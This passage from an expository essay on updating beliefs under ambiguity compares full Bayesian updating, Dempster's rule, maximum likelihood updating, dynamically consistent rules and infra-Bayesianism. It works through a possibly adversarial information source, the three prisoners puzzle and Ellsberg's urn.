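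After "H", for example, the ticket is worth at least 0.72 whatever the adversary does, so Total Information Agreement requires the agent to prefer it to 0.70 in cash. If the offer is 0.80 in cash, the candidates rank the two options differently, since the ticket is worth 0.72 if adversaries lie and 0.92 if they tell the truth. Default to Certainty then requires the agent to take the cash. Lin and Payró prove that a maxmin agent satisfying both axioms must keep all the updated priors (and mixtures of them). An agent satisfying only Total Information Agreement may keep a smaller set.

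Total Information Agreement is hard to reject. Default to Certainty is much more debatable, and Lin and Payró themselves see no conceptual reason why an agent must consider every reporting rule that might be in use. There seems to be a reason when the source is an adversary who wants the agent to choose badly, because he may use whichever rule hurts the agent most. But a captured source that is trying to build trust, or that cares about a different decision, has no reason to make this particular ticket a bad purchase.

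### Good news and bad news

An agent that updates in this way does not treat good and bad news alike. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described the effect in 2008 for investors who receive news of unknown quality. A Bayesian investor who thinks an asset is worth 100, and then receives a noisy signal of its value, moves the estimate part of the way towards the signal. With normally distributed errors, the fraction is

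(variance of the asset's value) / (variance of the asset's value + variance of the noise).

Suppose the asset's variance is 100 and the noise variance is between 25 and 300. The fraction is then between 0.25 and 0.8. A maxmin investor who holds the asset values it at the lowest estimate in the set. After a signal of 110, the investor moves only a quarter of the way, to 102.50. After a signal of 90, the investor moves four-fifths of the way, to 92. The investor therefore treats bad news as more reliable than good news. If the two signals are equally likely, the valuation averages 97.25, down from 100. Epstein and Schneider found that such investors dislike assets about which they expect poor information, and want compensation for holding them.

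The captured source produces the same pattern. Before the report, the ticket on H is worth 0.50 to the agent. A report of "H" raises this by 0.22, to 0.72, while "not-H" lowers it by 0.42, to 0.08. For a ticket on not-H, the two reports swap roles, so "not-H" raises its value by 0.22 and "H" lowers it by 0.42. The agent therefore reacts more strongly to reports against whichever ticket it is valuing, without favouring either hypothesis.

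This can make the agent too quick to sell, although the same rule protects it from liars when it buys. If it already owns a ticket on H and hears "not-H", it will accept any price above 0.08, because its worst case is now an adversary who tells the truth. If adversaries actually lie, the ticket is worth 0.28, and an agent that sells it for 0.10 loses 0.18 on average.

### Dilation

A report of "H" raises the value of a ticket on H when the capture probability is 0.2, but not when it is 0.6. At 0.6, the probability of H ranges from 0.36 to 0.96 after a report of "H" and from 0.04 to 0.64 after "not-H". The agent starts with a probability of exactly 0.5 and ends up with a wide interval around it, whichever report it receives. This effect is called dilation, and experimenters have since looked for it in the laboratory.

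The three prisoners puzzle is the standard example. A's chance of living starts at exactly 1/3. Once the guard names B as a prisoner who will die, it becomes *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the probability that the guard names B when he could name either B or C. A does not know *d*, so full Bayesian updating gives a range from 0 to 1/2, as Fagin and Halpern calculate. By symmetry, the range is the same if the guard names C. A therefore knows before asking that either answer will make his opinion vaguer.

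Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision from conditioning. The year before, they had published an analysis of which sets of priors are prone to it. Dilation depends on whether the priors leave open how the event and the report are related. When the event has an exact prior probability and only two reports are possible, dilation happens if and only if a given report raises the event's probability under one prior in the set and lowers it under another. Under any single prior, if one report raises the probability, the other must lower it. So the other report also moves the probability in opposite directions under those two priors, and the interval widens on both sides whichever report arrives.

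The guard fits this description. Hearing "B" is good news for A if the guard prefers to name B, and bad news if he prefers to name C. With the captured source, the report "H" can count against H only if the probability of capture exceeds 4/9 and adversaries lie often enough. Dilation thus begins exactly where the agent no longer knows whether the report supports H or counts against it. When the probability of capture is 0.2, the agent may not know how far to trust the source, but it knows that "H" favours H.

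Gong and Meng object that the agent's assumptions are inconsistent. A's upper probability of 1/2 after "B" requires a guard who always names B when he can, while the same figure after "C" requires a guard who always names C when he can. If *x* is A's chance of living after "B" and *y* is his chance after "C", the possible pairs all lie on the curve *y* = (1 − 2*x*)/(2 − 3*x*), which runs from (0, 1/2) through (1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 0). An agent that looks only at the two intervals might suppose that any pair of values from them is possible, including (0, 0). Gong and Meng call this overfitting, because the rule uses a different worst case for each report.

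The captured source has the same feature even where it does not dilate. The lower probability of H is 0.72 after "H", which is the value if adversaries lie, and 0.08 after "not-H", which is the value if they tell the truth. The two probabilities would be 0.72 and 0.28 if adversaries lied, and 0.92 and 0.08 if they told the truth. The two reports are equally likely in both cases, so each pair averages to the prior of 0.5. The two lower probabilities average only 0.40, which no single adversary could produce.

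This objection does not show that either interval is wrong. Once the guard has said "B", A needs to consider only which guards might have said it, and each figure between 0 and 1/2 is justified by some possible guard. The problem arises when A considers both intervals together, as he must when deciding whether to ask.

### Paying not to know

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a choice. After seeing the evidence, the agent can choose the act that is best given that evidence. The average result of choosing this way is at least as high as that of the single act the agent would have chosen without looking.

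Agents with sets of priors have no such guarantee. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) gave examples in which such agents would pay to avoid evidence, and Bradley and Steele work through a simple one in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016). Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and then draws a marble from it. A bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

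Before the agent learns which urn the coin toss selected, the probability of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet has an expected gain of 1 and the agent takes it. If the agent first learns that the urn is X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst-case expected gain is then −1, so a maxmin agent refuses the bet. It also refuses if it learns that the urn is Y. An agent that foresees this will pay any fee below 1 to avoid learning the urn, because it gains nothing by refusing the bet.

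A captured source can have the same effect. Suppose the probability of capture is 0.6 and the ticket on H costs 0.45. Without a report, the agent buys the ticket and expects to gain 0.05. Its lower probability for H is 0.36 after a report of "H" and 0.04 after "not-H". Both are below the ticket's price, so it doesn't buy in either case, and it would pay up to 0.05 to prevent the report. If the probability of capture is 0.2, the agent welcomes the report, because buying only after "H" gives an expected gain of at least 0.135.

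An agent in the captured source example could buy the ticket and ignore the report, so it has no need to avoid the source, even if an adversary probably controls it. Bradley and Steele remark that any sensible person would ignore useless evidence rather than pay to avoid it. The maxmin agent can't ignore the report, because it no longer thinks the ticket is worth 0.45 after hearing it. Game theorists accept that information can hurt a player if the other players know that he has it, but nobody in the urn example is reacting to what the agent knows.

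Defenders of full Bayesian updating have several answers. Gong and Meng, despite their objection, think that whether dilation is troubling depends on what the intervals mean. If an interval estimates some true probability, it is disturbing that more data should always widen it. If its ends are buying and selling prices, a wider interval only means that the agent declines more bets, which cannot lead to a sure loss. This answer works for an agent that has already heard the report, but it helps less when the agent is deciding whether to listen, because an agent that pays to avoid the report loses money.

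Another answer is that A lost no knowledge by hearing the report. Before the guard spoke, A did not know whether "B" would be good or bad news for him. His exact 1/3 was an average over both possible answers, in which the guard's habits cancelled out. Once A hears one answer, those habits no longer cancel. On this view, it would be odder for A to stay at exactly 1/3, because that would mean he knew the guard was impartial.

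The right decision can also be clear even when the interval is wide. Gong and Meng point out that if A could trade fates with C after hearing that B will die, he should, just as the Monty Hall contestant should switch doors.

Bradley and Steele keep full Bayesian updating and attribute the problem to the maxmin rule. They prefer a more permissive rule, under which an agent may choose any act unless some alternative is better under every prior in the set. After learning which urn the coin toss selected, the agent may then either take the bet or refuse it. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows it. According to earlier results that they cite, no rule for choosing with sets of priors can do better.

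This solution removes the protection the agent had as a buyer. After the original captured source says "H", the permissive rule allows the agent to pay 0.90 for the ticket, because the ticket is worth 0.92 if adversaries tell the truth. If they lie, it is worth 0.72.

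## The view behind Dempster-Shafer conditioning

An agent that updates every prior never counts a report as evidence for or against the priors themselves. It keeps considering both an adversary who always lies and one who pushes H, even if the report was more likely under one than the other. Dempster-Shafer conditioning began as a rule for belief functions, but on sets of priors it amounts to using the report to select a few of them and applying Bayes' rule only to those.

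### Dempster's rule on masses

Suppose the agent has written its beliefs as masses and learns that an event B has happened. It cuts every mass-bearing set down to the part that lies inside B, throws away the masses whose sets do not overlap B at all, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

m(A | B) = (total mass on sets whose overlap with B is A) / (total mass on sets that overlap B).

Gong and Meng compare this to using a cookie cutter in the shape of B. If the captured source says "H", the cutter removes every state in which it says "not-H":

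| Where the mass sat | Mass | After the report "H" |
|---|---|---|
| H, source says H | 0.36 | Supports H |
| H, source says not-H | 0.04 | Dropped |
| not-H, source says H | 0.04 | Supports not-H |
| not-H, source says not-H | 0.36 | Dropped |
| H, either report | 0.10 | Supports H |
| not-H, either report | 0.10 | Supports not-H |

This leaves 0.46 on H and 0.14 on not-H, so the probability of H is 0.46/(0.46 + 0.14) = 0.767. There is no interval, because no remaining set contains both an H state and a not-H state. After "not-H", the probability of H is 0.233.

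The same rule is a ratio of upper probabilities:

Upper(A | B) = Upper(A and B) / Upper(B).

Full Bayesian updating takes the largest ratio that any single prior gives. Dempster's rule divides the largest numerator by the largest denominator, even if they come from different priors. In this example both come from the prior where *a* = *b* = 1, so 0.767 is what Bayes' rule gives if a captured source always says "H". After "not-H", the agent uses the prior where *a* = *b* = 0, under which a captured source always says "not-H". In effect, the agent assumes that a captured source always says whatever the agent heard.

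This makes the agent very suspicious of its source. Its probability of capture rises from 0.20 to 0.20/0.60, or one third, the highest value any prior in the set allows. But the agent assumes that an adversary says "H" regardless of the truth, which only adds noise. It has ruled out an adversary who always lies, whose "H" would be evidence against H, so it will pay up to 0.767 for a ticket that is worth 0.72 if adversaries lie.

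In 1977 Suppes and Zanotti proposed an alternative, the geometric rule, which keeps only the masses that lie wholly inside the event. Here those are 0.36 and 0.04, so the probability of H is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9, the same as if capture were impossible. The agent drops the captured masses because a captured source might have said "not-H" instead. The rule is useless against an adversary because the answer would still be 0.9 if the probability of capture were 0.99.

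*On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* (Augustin and Schollmeyer, 2021) describes all three rules as Bayes' rule applied to different sets of priors. Full Bayesian updating uses the whole set. Dempster's rule uses only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability, and the geometric rule uses only those that gave it the lowest.

### The report as a disappointment

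In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991; journal version 1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler justify keeping the priors that made the report most likely by looking at the agent's choices before the report. To find out which of two acts an agent would prefer after an event, they assign both acts the same payoff if the event does not occur, and ask which the agent prefers beforehand. The choice of that payoff makes no difference to an expected utility maximizer, since it adds the same amount to the expected utility of both acts, but it can matter a great deal to a maxmin agent, because it affects which prior is the worst one.

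Suppose two packages both pay the agent an amount *z* if the source says "not-H". If the source says "H", one package gives the ticket on H and the other gives cash *y*. The price the agent would pay for the ticket after hearing "H" is the value of *y* that makes the two packages equally good.

If *z* = 1, the best outcome in the example, the ticket package pays 1 unless H is false and the source says "H". That combination has a probability of at most 0.14, so the package is worth 0.86. The cash package is worth least when the source is most likely to say "H", and its value is then 0.40 + 0.60*y*. The two packages are equal at *y* = 0.767, the same value that Dempster's rule gives. If *z* = 0, the worst outcome, the ticket package is worth 0.36 and the cash package is worth 0.40*y*, so they are equal at *y* = 0.90, the value that the geometric rule gives.

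| Off-event payoff *z* | Price of the ticket after "H" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.767 |

The price is lowest when the off-event payoff equals the price. Pires used this case to derive full Bayesian updating, so an agent that updates every prior is the most cautious buyer in the table.

Fixing the off-event payoff between the best and worst possible payoffs can produce preferences that no set of priors explains. With *z* fixed at 0.40, the agent would pay 0.80 for the ticket but only 0.367 for a ticket that pays half as much. A maxmin agent would pay exactly half as much for the second ticket, because halving every payoff halves the lowest expected payoff across its priors. According to Wang (2003), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a general result of this kind for the non-additive model, in which the agent gives each event a single weight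 and the weights of an event and its opposite may add up to less than 1. They showed that the updated preferences fit that model again only if the off-event payoff is the highest or the lowest possible.

Gilboa and Schmeidler call fixing the best outcome pessimistic, and think it suits an agent that already dislikes uncertainty. The agent behaves as if the best possible thing would have happened had the event not occurred, so the event is always a disappointment. A maxmin agent that would win a prize under "not-H" fears that "not-H" was never likely, so it judges its options by the priors that gave "H" the highest probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this maximum likelihood updating, after the statistical method of choosing the hypothesis that makes the data most probable. The rule can have strange results because the agent treats every report as bad news.

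The label "pessimistic" is confusing because Augustin and Schollmeyer call the same rule very optimistic. They are describing how much the agent concludes from one observation, while Gilboa and Schmeidler are describing what the agent imagines it has missed. With the captured source, the rule is pessimistic only compared with the geometric rule.

Maximum likelihood updating gives the same result as Dempster's rule when the agent's preferences fit both the multiple-prior model and the non-additive model, as they do for any belief function. Otherwise, the two rules can differ. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2022) gives an example in which Kate asks three experts about the economy and then learns that it is not growing.

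| Expert | Grows | Stays constant | Shrinks | Does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Second | 2/12 | 8/12 | 2/12 | 10/12 |
| Third | 1/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 11/12 |

Under maximum likelihood updating, Kate uses only the third expert's probabilities and gives a constant economy a probability of 4/11, or 0.36. The ratio of upper probabilities gives a range from 0.36 to 0.73, because it takes the highest probability of a constant economy from the second expert and the highest probability of no growth from the third. Full Bayesian updating gives 0.36 to 0.80.

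### Learning from ignorance

The best argument for dropping priors is that an agent sometimes cannot learn without doing so. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, point out that full Bayesian updating never gives a narrower interval than Dempster's rule, and gives the interval from 0 to 1 whenever the agent had no specific support for either the event in question or its opposite. They call this "oblivion rather than learning". The geometric rule does even worse, since an agent with no mass inside the observed event cannot apply it.

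Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's greatest boxer fights the greatest wrestler, and the agent has no idea who will win. Somebody also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events then says the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if the wrestler won. Under full Bayesian updating, the boxer's chance of winning still ranges from 0 to 1, and now the coin's chance of heads does too. Under Dempster's rule, half the mass starts on heads with either winner and half on tails with either winner. Conditioning on the witness's statement reduces these sets to "heads and boxer" and "tails and wrestler", so the boxer winning and the coin landing heads each have probability 1/2.

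The agent keeps what it knew about the coin, which seems sensible. But it also adopts a precise probability of 1/2 for the outcome of the fight, and it would have done the same if the witness had said that the coin and the winner did not match. Gong and Meng call this contraction and find it no less troubling than dilation. If the agent was going to end up at 1/2 whatever the witness said, it is unclear why it did not start there.

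Maximum likelihood updating can also narrow beliefs far too fast. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, considers an investor who knows nothing about a new drug and hears that it cured 75 of 100 patients. If she starts by treating every cure rate as possible and keeps only the one that makes this result most likely, she concludes that the cure rate is exactly 0.75. She would conclude the same from three cures in four patients.

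The same worry applies to the captured source. The report "H" had a probability of 0.60 if adversaries push H and 0.50 if they lie. The agent rejects the hypothesis that they lie because of that difference, but few statisticians would reject a hypothesis just because it made the data five-sixths as likely as its best rival did.

Dempster's rule prevents dilation in this example. If the probability of capture is 0.6, the agent moves from 0.50 to 0.60 after "H" and to 0.40 after "not-H". When capture is certain, it stays at 0.50 and ignores the source. The report can still harm the agent, although this behaviour seems sensible. With a capture probability of 0.6 and a ticket price of 0.45, the agent buys only after "H". If adversaries lie, the ticket is worth 0.36 after "H", so this policy loses 0.045 on average. Buying without listening would have gained 0.05. A maxmin agent that foresaw its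 own behaviour would pay up to 0.095 to avoid the report, compared with 0.05 if it updated every prior. *The ex-Ante non-optimality of the Dempster-Schafer updating rule for ambiguous beliefs* (Dow and Werlang) shows more generally that, for agents with non-additive beliefs, acting on Dempster's rule is not always the best policy as judged in advance.

### Focusing and revision

Part of the dispute comes from treating two tasks as one. Augustin and Schollmeyer, following Dubois and Prade, distinguish focusing from revision. In focusing, the agent applies its general knowledge, unchanged, to the case at hand. In revision, it takes the new information as a reason to change that knowledge. Full Bayesian updating is pure focusing. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule are strong revisions, because each relies on a single value from the range of probabilities that the priors gave the event.

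Smets (2013), in *About Updating*, shows with an election that the right rule depends on what has happened. There are five candidates, *a* to *e*. On Monday, 100 voters say whom they might still vote for:

- 5 will vote for *a*
- 8 are considering *a* and *b*
- 15 are considering *a*, *b* and *c*
- 21 are considering *b*, *c* and *d*
- 29 are considering everyone except *e*
- 22 are considering *d* and *e*

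That night *a* and *b* die in a car accident, which leaves 13 voters with no candidate. What share of the vote can *c* expect?

| What happens | Rule that fits | Share for *c* |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 voters stay at home | Dempster's rule | 17% to 75% |
| The 13 voters must choose among *c*, *d* and *e* | Yager and Kohlas's rule | 15% to 78% |
| The 13 voters switch to *c*, whose politics are closest | Imaging | 28% to 78% |
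| Everyone who was considering *a* or *b* drops out | Geometric rule | 0% |
| Nobody has died, and someone asks how the votes for *c*, *d* and *e* will divide | Full Bayesian updating | 0% to 75% |

(Smets gives 100% as the top of the last range, but the 22 voters who are choosing between *d* and *e* will not vote for *c*.)

Dempster's rule gives *c* at least 15 of the 87 remaining votes because, after the accident, the 15 people who were considering *a*, *b* and *c* can vote only for *c*. If nobody has died, all 15 may still vote for *a* or *b*, so *c* may get no votes.

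Hearing a report seems to resemble the election in which nobody died. When the source says "H", the agent learns only that this source is one of those that said "H". A captured source was not forced to say it, and some adversaries would have said "not-H" in the same state. Dempster's rule would fit if something had removed the adversary's other option, such as a technical fault that let the source send only "H".

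Smets also applies the rule to other cases. In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013), he describes an army camp with three posts. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard one post. The first soldier always goes to post 1 or 2, the second may go to any post, and the third always goes to post 1. An attacker sees that post 2 is empty. Dempster's rule moves the first soldier's mass of 1/3 to post 1, which already has the third soldier's 1/3, so the attacker believes to degree 2/3 that the guard is at post 1. Full Bayesian updating gives a lower bound of 1/2 on the probability that the guard is there, because the first soldier might always choose post 2, and then an empty post 2 would show that he is not on duty.

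The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to this use of the rule because finding post 2 empty is evidence about which soldier the officer picked, yet Dempster's rule leaves each soldier's chance at 1/3. Smets replies that the attacker has no probabilities for the soldiers' choices of post, and so cannot calculate such a change. Like Smith, he treats masses as measures of support, not as bounds on an unknown probability. He accepts that if there are probabilities for the soldiers' choices, even unknown ones, the attacker should update every prior. Shafer similarly warned in 1990, in a passage that Augustin and Schollmeyer quote, that people who treat masses as bounds on true probabilities and then combine them by Dempster's rule are "likely to obtain erroneous and misleading results".

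By that standard, Dempster's rule is wrong for the captured source as we have described it, because *a* and *b* are probabilities, though the agent doesn't know them. Even if an adversary's single, deliberate choice has no probability, as a defender of the rule could argue, that gives the agent no reason to ignore the possibility of a lie when it sets a price.

### Discounting an unreliable source

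Shafer's theory also has a more direct way to handle doubtful testimony. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes weakening a source's masses according to its reliability before combining them with other evidence. The agent multiplies each mass by the probability that the source is reliable and puts the remainder on the set of all possibilities, as Smith's detective did with his witness.

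An honest report of "H", taken alone, puts 0.9 on H and 0.1 on not-H. With reliability 0.8, these become 0.72 and 0.08, and the other 0.20 supports neither. The degree of belief in H is then 0.72 and the upper figure is 0.92, the same range as under full Bayesian updating. The agent must then combine this with its prior, which puts 0.5 on each hypothesis. Dempster's rule of combination multiplies the masses for every pair of sets, assigns each product to the pair's overlap, drops pairs with no overlap, and rescales the rest. Before rescaling, H receives 0.5 × (0.72 + 0.20) = 0.46 and not-H receives 0.5 × (0.08 + 0.20) = 0.14. After rescaling, the degree of belief in H is again 0.767.

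The calculation assumes that the agent ignores an unreliable source's report. This is reasonable for a broken thermometer or a witness who was looking the other way, but an adversary who knows the truth can do more damage than a broken thermometer.

Pichon, Dubois and Denœux addressed this in 2012 by distinguishing two ways a source can fail. It may be irrelevant, so that its report carries no information, or it may be relevant but untruthful, so that the agent should believe the opposite of what it says. Ordinary discounting covers only irrelevance. If the agent instead assumes that a captured source always lies, the 0.20 moves from "either" to not-H, and the probability of H after "H" falls to 0.72. If it assumes that half of captured sources lie and the other half are irrelevant, the probability is about 0.745.

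So the agent can represent a hostile source with masses, but it has to specify how likely the source is to lie, which is much the same number that critics of the Bayesian approach said the agent didn't have.

### Softer ways of dropping priors

Several economists have looked for a rule between keeping every prior and keeping only the most successful ones. Kovach suggests a threshold rule, under which the agent keeps a prior if the probability it gave the event is at least some fraction of the highest probability any prior gave it. A fraction of 0 gives full Bayesian updating, and a fraction of 1 gives maximum likelihood updating. Kate might reasonably stop listening to the first expert, who gave "no growth" a probability of only 5/12, and keep the second, who gave it 10/12.

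With the captured source, the lower probability of H stays at 0.72 until the threshold passes 5/6, when the agent drops the adversary who always lies. At a threshold of 0.9, the lower probability is about 0.74. Kovach thinks an agent may want a lower threshold for a less reliable source, since the agent can infer less from what such a source says. An agent that did this would probably keep the liar, and its lower probability would stay at 0.72.

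*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) proposes shrinking the whole set of priors towards those that best predicted the evidence, instead of discarding some of them. In this example, even a little shrinking raises the lower probability. Moving every prior halfway raises it to 0.41/0.55, or about 0.745.

Dropping priors also makes the order of the evidence matter. Kovach shows that early information can have too much influence under his rule, because the agent never recovers the priors it has dropped, and that only full Bayesian updating is sure to avoid this. The effect can be severe. Suppose that a source reports twice and is either honest both times or captured both times, that an adversary has fixed habits *a* and *b*, and that the agent uses maximum likelihood updating after each report. After "H", the agent keeps only the adversary who always says "H". If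 the source then says "not-H", the agent concludes that it cannot be captured, so an adversary can pass as honest by contradicting himself. An agent that waited for both reports before updating would have kept the adversary who tosses a fair coin, and would have put the probability of capture at about 0.41.

In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, Suleymanov (2021) gives the agent a benchmark prior for ordinary choices and a set of plausible alternatives. When news arrives, the agent picks the alternative closest to the benchmark among those that made the news most likely, and applies Bayes' rule to it. In Ellsberg's urn, where the agent knows only that a third of the marbles are red, the benchmark might give each colour a probability of 1/3. If the agent learns that a drawn marble is not yellow, ordinary conditioning gives blue a probability of 1/2. Suleymanov's agent suspects that the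 urn never held any yellow marbles and gives blue 2/3.

This agent can look like an ordinary Bayesian until it hears something. With the captured source, its benchmark might be an adversary who tosses a coin, and Bayes' rule would then give 0.82 after "H". Suleymanov's formula gives 0.767 however the adversary behaves in the benchmark. The rule is softer in how it chooses among the surviving priors, but it drops no fewer priors. Suleymanov offers it mainly to explain common departures from Bayes' rule, such as confirmation bias, which gives little reason to think a cautious agent should update this way.

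In Hill's account, an agent drops or keeps a prior depending on how confident it was in that prior. The agent has nested sets of priors. The smallest contains its most precise opinions, which it holds with the least confidence, while the larger sets represent weaker claims that it is surer of. Each set has a threshold, which is lower for larger sets. After an event, the agent removes from each set the priors that gave the event a probability below that set's threshold, then applies Bayes' rule to the rest. If this leaves a set empty, the agent uses the next larger one. Full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating are both special cases.

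Hill's main example is an investor with a precise model of the stock market who then sees a crash to which the model gave almost no probability. Bayes' rule would require him to keep the model, but under Hill's rule he drops it and keeps only what he was more confident about, such as the values of certain parameters.

The same thing could happen with a source. Suppose an agent believes, without much confidence, that its source is honest and right 90% of the time. It is more confident of a weaker claim, that the source is honest with probability at least 0.8. The first belief corresponds to a smaller set of priors with a threshold of 0.05, and the second to a larger set with a threshold of 0.01. The agent then learns that the source's last five reports were all false. An honest source would do this with probability 0.00001, so the smaller set is left empty. In the larger set, only priors on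 which a captured source often lies can reach 0.01, and on all of them the source is now almost certainly captured. An agent that had started with only the single precise prior would still be sure that the source was honest. Hill's rule can therefore correct misplaced trust, but only after the source does something an honest source would hardly ever do, and a careful adversary will avoid doing that.

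## The view that the agent should keep the plan it made in advance

An agent that expects a report can decide beforehand how it will respond to each possible message. Its choices are dynamically consistent if it still wants to follow that plan once the report arrives. This is always true of an agent that updates a single prior by Bayes' rule, but often not of an agent with a set of priors under the rules described so far. Some economists and mathematicians think this inconsistency is the problem to fix, so they start from the best plan and look for an updating rule that lets the agent carry it out.

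### One urn and two plans

Someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn (30 red, 60 blue or yellow in unknown proportion) and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or blue and wins 1 for a correct guess. The agent knows in advance what it will receive if the marble is yellow.

If yellow pays 1, a plan to bet on blue wins on blue or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. A plan to bet on red wins on red or yellow, and that probability may be as low as 1/3 because there may be no yellow marbles. The maxmin plan is therefore to bet on blue. If yellow pays nothing, a plan to bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a plan to bet on blue may have no chance of winning, so the maxmin plan is to bet on red.

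The agent then learns that the marble is not yellow. Under full Bayesian updating, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3, so the agent bets on red. Dempster's rule keeps only the prior with no yellow marbles, under which "not yellow" was certain. Red then has probability 1/3 and blue 2/3, so the agent bets on blue.

| | Yellow pays 1 | Yellow pays 0 |
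|---|---|---|
| Best plan in advance | Blue (2/3 against 1/3) | Red (1/3 against 0) |
| Choice under full Bayesian updating | Red | Red |
| Choice under Dempster's rule | Blue | Blue |

Each rule makes the agent depart from one of the plans. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a very similar urn to argue that any agent that considers only what can still happen will do the same. Once yellow is ruled out, the remaining bets are identical in the two cases, so such an agent must choose the same colour in both.

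Breaking a plan can lose the agent money. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent updates every prior. On hearing that the marble is not yellow, it will pay up to 1/3 to exchange its bet on blue for one on red. If it pays 0.30, its lowest expected total, judged before the draw, falls from 0.67 to 0.03. Even if the exchange is free, that total falls to 1/3, so an agent that foresees the exchange would pay up to 1/3 not to hear whether the marble is yellow.

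### Keeping the priors that support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff define dynamic consistency narrowly. If an event happens after the agent has chosen an act, that act must still be at least as good as every available act that would have paid the same had the event not happened. Without the restriction to those acts, the requirement would be absurd. Someone who spreads a fixed budget over several horses will wish after the race that they had put it all on the winner, but this doesn't make the original plan a mistake.

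Their rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors. The agent finds the priors under which the planned act is the best choice once the event has happened. It keeps at least one of these and may also keep any other prior that rates the planned act at least as highly after the event. The most cautious version keeps as many priors as this allows.

If yellow pays 1, the agent keeps the priors with at least 30 blue marbles. The probability of blue after "not yellow" is then between 1/2 and 2/3, and the agent bets on blue as planned. If yellow pays nothing, the agent keeps the priors with at most 30 blue marbles. The probability of red is then between 1/2 and 1, and the agent bets on red.

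The prior with 30 marbles of each colour is in both sets, and an agent that kept only this one would be indifferent between red and blue and could carry out either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show that adding a third option can rule out this compromise. Suppose the agent may also take 0.60 in cash if the marble isn't yellow. The cash changes neither plan, but to turn it down later the agent must give its planned colour a probability of at least 0.60. That requires at least 45 blue marbles if the plan was blue and at most 20 if the plan was red. No prior meets both conditions, so what the agent believes after the report must depend on what yellow would have paid.

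This kind of consistency is also fragile, because the agent may keep its plan only out of indifference. Suppose yellow pays 1, and the agent may choose a bet that pays 1 on red and 2 on blue, a bet that pays 3 on red and nothing on blue, or any mixture of the two. The best plan is the equal mixture, which pays 2 on red and 1 on blue. Because blue and yellow then pay the same, the plan is worth 4/3 whatever the urn contains. After "not yellow", no set of priors makes this mixture strictly the best. If the lowest probability of red in the set is below 1/2, the agent prefers the mixture that pays 1.5 on each colour. If it is above 1/2, the agent prefers the bet that pays 3 on red. At exactly 1/2, all three are equally good, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no updating rule that produces a set of priors can always preserve a strict preference for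 the plan, or the agent's whole ranking of the available acts.

### Changing the set of priors instead

In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept full Bayesian updating and restricted the sets of priors an agent may start with. They require the set to be rectangular. If the agent is going to learn the answer to some question, the set must include every prior formed by combining probabilities the agent considers possible for the answers with conditional probabilities it considers possible after each answer. The worst case for a whole plan then consists of the worst cases after each answer, so the agent never wants to depart from the plan.

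The set of priors for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" may be anything from 1/3 to 1, and so may the probability of red given "not yellow", but the two always multiply to 1/3. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to allow every combination of the two, so the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. The agent now plans to bet on red even if yellow pays 1, because it thinks blue and yellow together could have probability 0. It is consistent, but it has given up the one thing it knew about the urn, which is that the probability of red is 1/3.

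The same problem arises with the captured source. When the probability of capture is 0.2, the prior probability of H changes from 0.50 to a range from 0.34 to 0.66. When the probability of capture is 0.6, the range is 0.10 to 0.90. The full Bayesian agent paid to avoid the report when a ticket on H cost 0.45. An agent with the range from 0.10 to 0.90 will not, but only because it would have refused the ticket even without the report.

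Rectangular sets make sense when the agent is ignorant about each stage separately. For example, the colour of a first marble might decide which of two other urns the second is drawn from, and a different person might have filled each of the three urns. Rectangular sets make less sense for a source whose habits affect every report it could give, since the same pair of numbers, *a* and *b*, describes the adversary whether it reports "H" or "not-H".

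### Storing the value of what did not happen

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a third approach, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. They wanted to describe how an AI system could learn about a world that is too complex for it to model exactly, partly because that world contains the system itself. The updating rule can be understood without considering that aim.

In infra-Bayesianism, a belief is a set of pairs (*m*, *b*). The first element, *m*, gives each state a weight of zero or more, like a probability distribution whose weights need not add up to 1. The second, *b*, is a single number that stores expected utility from states the agent has already ruled out. An act that pays *f*(*s*) in state *s* is worth

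V(*f*) = the lowest value, over all pairs, of [the sum of *m*(*s*) × *f*(*s*) over all states] + *b*.

An ordinary set of priors is the special case in which the weights in each pair add up to 1 and *b* is 0.

To update on an event E, the agent needs a function *g* that gives its payoff in every state outside E. It then changes each pair in two ways:

- It sets the weight *m*(*s*) to zero in every state outside E and leaves the other weights alone.
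- It adds to *b* the sum of *m*(*s*) × *g*(*s*) over the states outside E, using the old weights.

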